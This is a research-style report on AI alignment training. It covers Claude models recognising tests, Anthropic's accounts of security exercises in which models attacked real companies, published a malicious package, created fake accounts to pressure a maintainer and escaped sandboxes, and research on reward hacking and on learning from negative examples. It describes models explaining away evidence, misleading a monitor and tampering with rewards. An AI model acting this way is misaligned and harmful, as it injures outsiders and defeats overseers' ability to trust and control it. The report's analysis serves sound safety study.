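Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, because its training included scenarios built to resemble the tests. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives this explanation for Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how an Anthropic team steered Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested, which helped with an audit before the model's release.

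Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models in most of the repair experiments, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so they couldn't have learned about it from their pretraining data. They could still have noticed that a scenario looked artificial, and training on thousands of similar scenarios might have made them better at noticing. This is less of a concern with the difficult advice data, because its conversations don't look like the tests.

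Kutasov and colleagues list several other limits. Their tests cover a finite set of situations, so they can't rule out harmful actions in others. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and the methods might work less well on more capable ones. Other companies' models may also respond differently. The methods don't replace good rewards, since they probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged it.

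Some later tests suggest that the repair has limited reach. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the full set of new methods, interfered with a simulated experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke such failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary use.

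In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team also cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The test-like scenarios fit that description well. Difficult advice looks like an exception, but the evidence comes from three tests and one automated assessment.

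Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are compatible with Lindsey's view, because each method targeted a failure that researchers could already measure, whereas Anthropic wants Claude's character to hold up in situations nobody has thought to test.

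## Security exercises in which Claude attacked real systems

In "capture the flag" security exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Attacking is the right decision as long as the target belongs to the exercise. In 2026, Claude models were given exercises that had been connected to the internet by mistake, a situation nobody had thought to test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the models attacked outsiders. The models had few cues to stop, so their attacks are consistent with the idea that harmful actions look routine when reasons to refrain are missing. But one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, often continued after such reasons appeared.

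### Four exercises that reached the internet

The same outside company built all the exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. The incidents spanned seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each.

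| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the internet early on | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
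| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company and, in the worst run, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside machine and read someone's personal information |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed all but the Opus 4.6 incident. The company then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify what they are doing, and for recklessness, which means continuing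 to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

This account of the four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

### Missing reasons to stop

None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. The statement that there was no internet access described the environment but didn't forbid anything, so the model had no rule to follow once the statement turned out to be false. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, list the permitted targets, and check beforehand that the exercise has a solution (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs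 of reality and had no intended solution using only permitted targets.

The best evidence that such cues matter comes from Opus 4.7. The model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company had the right name and its site was reachable from the exercise's network. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with different additions and recorded what the model did to the real site.

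| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already believed it, but signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. When Anthropic replayed key moments without those signs, the model's written reasoning questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. This closely matches the definition of a routine action used for the storage agent.

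However, the situation here lacked a cue, which is different from a gap in the training data. Opus 4.7 must have learned to respect a notice forbidding access, because the notice worked. But it apparently hadn't learned to check for permission when nobody had mentioned it.

The research model also lacked an easy way to stop. Anthropic replayed its transcript with an added command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In replays from a later point, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command was broken. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* found that offering a refusal tool made refusals more common, and a working way to stop might have prevented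 at least two of these incidents.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Ignorance that the systems were real is a poorer explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident without its context, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real after 1% of its actions and as simulated after 72%.

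Part of that gap is reasonable, because the copies did not see the instructions describing a simulation. Anthropic also raises the possibility that a model expects simulations because it has mostly trained in them. If 999 of 1,000 training environments are simulated, then by the formula for the log-odds of acting, the model would need evidence 999 times as common on the real internet as in a simulation before it should consider the two equally likely. One-sided data would then have produced a harmful expectation.

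But such an expectation can't explain why the model's behaviour barely changed when its stated belief changed. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of them, the same as before.

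Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet made Claude abandon the planned upload in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

The models also became less likely to follow a rule within a few turns of reading it. When a user message limited the task to the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if that message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. A short restraint example, in which the rule comes immediately before the decision, would not prepare a model to follow a rule it read several turns earlier.

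Mythos 5's answers to questions cast further doubt on its stated beliefs. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was private, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. Anthropic found no proof that the model was knowingly misleading anyone. Tools that translate its internal activity into text showed signs of "this is real" at 19% of the actions where it had called the environment simulated. Their output can be made up, though, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

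The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. In a later test, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Written reasons mostly accompanied better decisions in the training experiments of Si and colleagues and of Kutasov and colleagues, but here they served as excuses. A transcript that contains reasons is therefore not necessarily a good example of judgement.

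### The UK replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026, during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, though AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

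AISI's tasks also contained few cues to refrain. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution. The institute also hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have changed what Mythos 5 did. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected passages that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the attack could not reach the flag. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while software invented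 the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 clarifications. After about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A plain statement that the maintainer was out of scope had stopped no attacks, but when the researchers added a section ordering the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

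The experiment may make restraint look harder than it usually is, because the edited summary still listed continuing the attack as a next step and the model had already begun attacking. People also normally put rules in a prompt, and a model may give those more weight than rules in its own notes.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, as Mythos 5 did. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this gap in chat.

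Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. All the invalid arguments favoured carrying on, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

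Many attacks involved no such argument. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The same situation can therefore lead to both routine actions and bad judgements, and a lack of training examples that show restraint explains the routine actions more easily.

### Attack rates in simulations

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour is. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, across 100 scenarios.

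| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns differ partly because of the definitions. For example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs in AISI's scenarios, which would count as severe in Anthropic's test.

Anthropic advises caution about the rates it reports, because the AI system that plays the outside world in these tests actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in normal use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written that the people or systems it was dealing with were fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic still considers it worrying that a model would treat that belief as permission, since models can't reliably tell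 when they are in a simulation.

The lower rates of newer models may not reflect better judgement. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models have improved or have become better at recognising such tests. Practical obstacles can also keep rates low. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons it gave for stopping were obstacles to the attack rather than harm or scope.

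The problem extends beyond security exercises. Anthropic also gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could complete only by leaving a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all of its replications.

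### The search for causes in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It used a classifier to look for milder forms during reinforcement learning (RL), such as reasoning that a shortcut broke the rules but was worth taking because the tests wouldn't check for it. The share of Mythos 5's training attempts with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in RL to 2.0% late in RL. The share should have risen if the rewards had consistently encouraged such reasoning, but the classifier could detect only bias that the model expressed in words.

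In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of a fault.

Stronger evidence suggests that a shortage of examples of restraint played a part. Anthropic had built a few "alignment environments", RL tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle, unlike in tasks that reward only completion.

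Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because the environments seemed to make the model lazy. The released version was also trained with a penalty for asking needless questions, so the environments were not the only difference between the two. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

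In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from the middle of RL and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10:

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through RL | 5.2 |
| Released model | 4.1 |
| Trained from the checkpoint with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

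The extra restraint examples helped, but the score also fell without them, so other parts of the training must have helped too. The scores measure reasoning and don't show whether the extra environments would have prevented the attack.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic suspects that defective training tasks, which either let a model cheat or are impossible to complete honestly, also contributed to the incidents. In April 2026 the company paused other changes to its RL environments for about a month while it overhauled them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

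To test the effects of such tasks, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated or a review had found that it could. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In a simplified simulation of this incident, the specially trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did.

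The same model had behaved much better before this training, which is good evidence that the exploitable tasks caused the change. But the experiment used a high concentration of these tasks, while Anthropic's ordinary training mixes any faulty tasks with many sound ones. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks of this kind, but not that it caused the four incidents.

Exploitable tasks are also a different problem from a lack of cases where the model should refrain, because they reward the wrong decision. A training task might, for example, reward the storage agent for deleting another team's contracts. Adding tasks in which the agent should leave a folder alone would teach it the opposite, and Anthropic found that alignment environments can substantially reduce cheating. But the faulty task would keep rewarding the deletion until someone fixed or removed it.

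## Training on bad examples labelled as bad

Several experiments suggest that labelling a harmful example as bad does little to stop a language model from learning to produce it. An obvious way to try to correct one-sided data is to add such labelled examples, so the storage agent's training set could include the deletion of another team's contracts, marked "never do this". These labels work in hard negative mining, where a detector learns to produce the label when given the picture, but a language model usually learns to produce the example itself.

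### Code marked "do not use"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested the remedy on insecure code by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets, most of which mixed clean code with one kind of material about security flaws. Enkhbayar then prompted for ordinary functions, such as database queries and logins.

| Material in the training data | Outputs with the flaws |
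|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without insecure code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, such as news of a breach | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant. But the experiment was probably too small to show that the warnings had no effect. All six rates are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per dataset. With samples that small, the results are also consistent with a warning that lowers the rate by 25 percentage points. The warned examples did clearly make insecure code more common, since the rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance.

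The model trained on warnings included the warning in every output. When asked for a login function, it would write "DO NOT USE", usually followed by insecure code. A programmer who reads the warning may throw the code away, but software will run an agent's delete call even if a warning comes before it.

Enkhbayar argues that the model learns what text follows a warning, but not why the warning is there. Enkhbayar looked for evidence inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature associated with running code was about equally active for insecure code with and without a warning, and much less active for secure code. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both kinds of insecure output contain similar code, so a feature that responds to the code would be about equally active with or without a warning. The analysis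 also used a different model from the main experiment.

### Statements marked as false

A similar problem occurs with factual claims in a much larger model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents at a time, each set supporting one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides repeating such claims when asked about them directly, the models often relied on them when writing software or making rough estimates, for example of a bakery's maintenance budget, including in languages that the documents had not used.

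Disclaimers that the documents were false did not prevent this. They weakened belief only in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Labels may therefore work best when the model already has good reason to reject the labelled content. They may work less well for the storage agent, because nothing in its general knowledge contradicts the claim that a particular folder is safe to delete.

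Warnings given after training had mixed results. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the prompt "Your training may be compromised" cut insecure code to zero, while instructions to write secure code had no effect. When Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent fine-tuning had included something false, the models' belief in the false claims fell only slightly.

### Why the label may not hold

Next-token training raises the probability of each piece of text given what comes before it. If a warning comes before a bad action, training makes the action more likely after the warning, and it can also make the model more likely to write the warning. The overall probability of the bad action is:

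P(bad) = P(label) × P(bad, given the label) + P(no label) × P(bad, given no label)

Suppose the storage agent writes "never do this" for 80% of requests, deletes the folder in 90% of those cases, and never deletes a folder otherwise. It has learned to delete folders only when it writes the warning, but it still deletes 72% of them. Enkhbayar's model wrote the warning every time, so the results don't show how often it would have written insecure code without one.

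Developers can prevent this by controlling the label themselves. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of the training text, then setting the probability of the "bad" marker to zero when the model writes. This removes the first term of the formula but doesn't guarantee that the second stays small, because the model uses the same weights with and without the label.

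A newer technique, inoculation prompting, puts the label in the training prompt. As Anthropic describes it, developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in each prompt, for example by telling the model to write code that merely passes the tests. They leave out the request when they use the model. In Anthropic's example, a model trained this way on cheating solutions then writes correct ones.

Labelling bad examples as bad can keep a model from misbehaving under ordinary prompts, but other prompts can still bring the behaviour out. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment with training on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to coding. Models trained on this code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did not show this wider misbehaviour with an ordinary prompt. They did show it when told "You are evil", to some degree when told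 "You write insecure code", and even when told "You write secure code".

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar leak with an invented word that marked bad training data as quarantined. Prompts containing the word made the trained model misbehave more. Prompts that negated the label or replaced the word with an English synonym often did too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. The model had apparently learned to respond more to the word than to what the sentence said about it. A developer who writes "you are not in quarantine" could therefore trigger the behaviour they meant to prevent.

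### Passwords that training only discouraged

A penalty is a stronger signal than a written warning, because it lowers the probability of the bad text directly. Even so, Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed that a model can later produce text that it has seen only in examples of what to avoid. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and had three stages:

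1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO on preference pairs made 2,560 particular passwords very unlikely after "regular".
3. The model learned to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued.

The remaining 5% had appeared only as passwords to avoid. After "reverse", the model still gave them a probability that peaked, on average, 13% above a random guess. The model had to store information about a password to avoid it, and training on the other passwords taught it to use that information in a new context.

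The effect is small, and according to *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a post about the same experiment, it appeared only in some models and only when the held-back passwords were less than a quarter of the total. It also required the two prompt words and freezing half of the network during part of training. Roger calls this a worst-case toy setting. The result is a reason to keep real passwords and unpatched security holes out of penalised examples, but it doesn't show that penalties usually backfire.

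### Learning from failed trajectories

Song, Yin and colleagues report in *Trial and Error* that agents can perform better when they collect their own failures while exploring and then learn from them. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that doesn't require a matching success for each failure. They added a sentence to each training request asking for a solution that answers the question "correctly" or "incorrectly", depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. After training, they always asked for a correct solution.

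Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,000 successful trajectories, both with and without 10,000 failed ones, and tested it on school mathematics problems, for which it could use a calculator.

| Training data | Correct answers | Faulty tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Successes and unmarked failures | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Successes and marked failures | 46.9% | 7.9% |

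Adding the failures without a label produced most of the improvement. A trajectory with a wrong final answer can contain many sound steps, and the researchers found that the model learned better reasoning and planning from the failures. In that respect, they served as extra positive examples. Labelling them reduced the bad habits the model also picked up, but it still made faulty calls more than twice as often as a model trained on successes alone.

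The quality of the failures mattered too. The trajectories in the table came from GPT-3.5. When the researchers used failures from a weaker model instead, average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell from 55.9% to 52.7%. None of these tests measured harm, and a faulty call here is a mistake in using the calculator.

### Wrong answers as a basis for comparison

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a way to benefit from wrong answers even though training makes them more likely. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers, then scored each option by subtraction:

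score = log-probability from the "correct" copy − log-probability from the "wrong" copy

On a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the right answer 60.0% of the time before training and 66.3% after training on correct answers. With the subtraction, it reached 81.2%. The copy trained on wrong answers had learned to favour them, as the account of next-token training predicts. Its preferences helped only because the researchers counted them against an option.

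Plausible wrong answers helped most. If a question asks which substance is a compound, "salt water" is a more useful wrong answer than a phrase from an unrelated test. Training on correct answers alone had barely reduced the probability of such mistakes. This is consistent with a likelihood ratio being hard to learn from one class of cases, although the gain could partly reflect a style that wrong options share. The method is also limited in practice because it ranks supplied answers and can't easily write new ones. Like the calculator experiment, this one measured accuracy and not harm.

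### Agentic Critical Training

An agent can practise this kind of comparison before it learns to act. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, start from expert trajectories and add a training stage with four steps:

1. At each point in a trajectory, the untrained model proposes an action of its own.
2. The researchers discard the proposal if it matches the expert's action.
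3. The model sees both actions in random order, reasons about them and picks one.
4. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and at most 0.1 for picking the other.

The model then learns to imitate the expert and, optionally, goes through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Across two models and three simulated settings (household chores, online shopping and science experiments), adding the stage before imitation raised scores by an average of 5.85 points when only imitation followed, and by 4.12 points when reinforcement learning was also used.

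The researchers also tried other ways of using the same pairs of actions with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. These are average scores over the three settings, out of 100, after the full training:

| Extra stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Imitating the right choice | 54.2 |
| DPO on the pairs | 56.2 |
| Reward for the right choice, without an instruction to reason | 53.7 |
| Agentic Critical Training | 57.9 |

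The pairs alone were therefore not enough. Rewarding the choice helped only when the model also reasoned about it, and DPO achieved a little under half of the gain. However, imitating the right choice did slightly better on household tasks in unfamiliar settings.

The comparison stage also made the model harder to mislead. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the trained model picked the right action in 50.75% of cases, compared with 2.25% for the original model. Resistance to bad arguments would be useful in an agent that tends to explain away evidence, as Claude Mythos 5 did. But the arguments here were about household chores, and the model had not produced them itself.

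All the agent tests measure task success. The example closest to harm is an agent trained by imitation that buys a product without checking the customer's price limit. The method also assumes that the expert's action is better than the model's proposal, so it can't teach restraint that the demonstrations lack. If every expert trajectory ended with a deleted folder and the storage agent proposed asking the owner, this training would reward it for judging that asking was worse than deleting.

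### Keeping the bad action out of what the model imitates

Developers can also show a model a bad example without training it to write one. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts. They left the toxic sentences visible but excluded them from the loss, so the model learned to predict only the harmless text around them. It became better at recognising toxicity than a model trained normally on the same posts, and it wrote significantly less toxic text. The researchers measured harm only in the model's text, not in its actions.

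The same approach could work for the storage agent. Developers might include a wrongful deletion in its training data, exclude that call from the loss, and train the agent only on noticing and reporting the mistake. Lowering the probability of the bad text is riskier. In the Reddit experiment, it made the model worse at predicting harmless posts, much as suppressing bad tool calls made the model worse at similar good ones.

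Another option is to describe the bad action without reproducing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful web text as explanations of its risks. Evidence from prompts supports this approach. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models after one of their tool calls had failed. When the models chose among a fixed set of calls, the record of the failure raised the probability of repeating the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of this effect. Similarly, Enkhbayar's prose descriptions of security flaws led to insecure code far less often than the examples with warnings did.

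A negative example is most likely to teach a model to avoid a bad action when training favours a better action in the same situation, or when the model learns to judge the bad action without learning to write it. If the model is trained to imitate the bad action, it learns to perform it, and only the label can keep it from using that ability.

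## What a balanced set of restraint examples contains

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that can look up, cancel and refund orders. Its developers have thousands of records of completed cancellations and want to add restraint examples. For each decision the agent faces, a balanced set needs cases where acting is right and cases where it is wrong, alike in almost everything except the fact that should decide the matter. Adding one refusal for every cancellation does not guarantee this. If every refusal concerns an obvious fraud, the agent learns nothing about an honest customer whose order has already shipped.

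### Why contrast matters more than equal counts

In chat, a few hundred well-matched examples can balance safety and over-refusal better than thousands of general ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two ways to limit over-refusal while a model learns to refuse harmful requests. One adds about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the other adds 248 harmless requests that share features with the harmful ones. The smaller set gave a substantially better balance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones and also reports fewer false refusals, but its training sets differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

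A robot trained only on safe tasks can also carry out unsafe ones that need the same movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. After training on safe tasks only, a real robot arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. The researchers then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches an unsafe task and withdraws. Completion of unsafe tasks fell to 0.4%, while completion of safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on pairs whose two versions looked nearly alike, so matching the number of demonstrations did not solve the hardest cases.

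Refusals made up half of the data in that experiment but only 3% in Kang and colleagues' computer-use experiment, and both agents improved greatly. These results give some support for including matched cases, but neither team tested a range of ratios, so choosing a ratio is still a judgement.

### What each record contains

The shop's rules allow the agent to cancel an order that has not shipped, and to refund up to $200 to the original card, once the customer has clearly asked for it. Larger refunds need a manager's approval. A record for this agent could have six fields:

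| Field | Example | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A customer wants to cancel "my order for the desk lamp", and a search lists two unshipped lamp orders | Experiments with agents |
| Tempting action | Cancel the first order on the list | Judgement |
| Fact that defeats it | The second order fits the request equally well | Experiments with agents |
| Reason | Nothing shows which order the customer means, and the agent can't restore a cancelled order | Experiments, mostly in chat |
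| Right alternative | Ask which one, giving the date and address of each | Experiments with agents |
| Small change that would make acting right | Remove the second order | Experiments in chat and robotics |

Each example trains the model on the situation, the reason to refrain and the right alternative. Developers keep the tempting action in their own notes and out of the text the model imitates, because a warning label does little to stop a model from learning the action. The fact that makes the tempting action wrong has to appear in the situation or in something the agent can look up.

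To choose the right alternative, the developers need a standard for when the agent may act. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose one based on the claims behind an action, such as the claim that only one order fits the customer's description. The agent may act if each claim meets one of three conditions:

- The agent has seen that the claim is true.
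- The user has settled it in answer to a question.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while someone can still undo the action.

The agent should look something up when a lookup can settle the claim, and ask when none can. The third condition is the least dependable. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a tool for restoring records, 12 acted despite a doubt in at least one run, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs where they did so. The shop would do better to treat every cancellation as final.

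The reason given in an example must also be true. In an airline test from *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent cancelled a booking and told the customer that it qualified for a full refund because it was less than 24 hours old. The booking was older than that, the airline had not cancelled the flight, and the customer had neither a business-class ticket nor travel insurance. An automatic check could compare each reason with the booking record before the example enters the training set.

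The same rules determine which small change would make the action allowed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes customers who relabel an accidental booking as a "change of plans" or keep asking for an exception. Neither makes the booking eligible, but a business-class ticket or a booking made within the last 24 hours would. Pairs of records that differ only in the booking time or only in the customer's insistence show the model that the time affects eligibility and the insistence doesn't.

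### One request in six versions

A matched family of examples starts from one request and changes one thing at a time. Here the customer writes, "Please cancel my order for the desk lamp and refund my card." In the basic version, the account has one lamp order, which cost $60 and has not shipped.

| Change from the basic version | Right response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cancel the order and refund the card without asking anything | Act |
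| The account has a second unshipped lamp order | Ask which one the customer means | Ask |
| The order has shipped | Decline to cancel it and explain how to return the lamp | Decline |
| The customer also wants a $20 credit, which no tool can issue | Cancel and refund the order, and say that the agent can't issue the credit | Do part |
| The lamp cost $340 | Send the request to a manager and tell the customer that it is waiting for approval | Report |
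| The order page shows a cancellation already in progress | Make no further call and tell the customer | Stop |

In the basic version, the agent has no need to ask "Are you sure?" because the customer has named the action, only one order fits, and the rules permit the refund. Agents often ask needless questions like this. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) counted 609 questions from agents that operate computers for simulated users, and found that 53% concerned something the user had already said, while only 24% concerned something the user had left out.

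The responses in the table are not interchangeable, even where none of them involves a refund. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent rightly issued no refund because proof of an earlier cancellation was unavailable, but it reported that the refund was blocked when it should have deferred the decision. An agent can also report something it never did. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a refund needs approval from the finance department, and one of the wrong replies claims that the agent has passed the request on. The $340 version should therefore include the call that contacts the manager as well as the sentence about it.

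The set also needs examples in which the agent should complete only the permitted part of a request. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer wants refunds for two orders, each to the card used for the other order, but will accept refunds to the original cards if the shop doesn't allow the swap. One agent tried the swap, which the shop prohibited, while a better one refunded both orders to the original cards. Refusing the whole request would also have been a mistake, because the customer was willing to accept a refund the shop allowed.

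Five of the six versions call for some restraint, so a model trained on many such families could learn that lamp orders are dangerous. The developers should add changes that look important but are not, such as a rude customer or an odd reason for cancelling. In the shipped version, they can add pressure that should not change what the model does. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) includes a customer who insists on cancelling a delivered order when only their other order, which is pending, can be cancelled, and another customer who says that a phone representative approved the cancellation.

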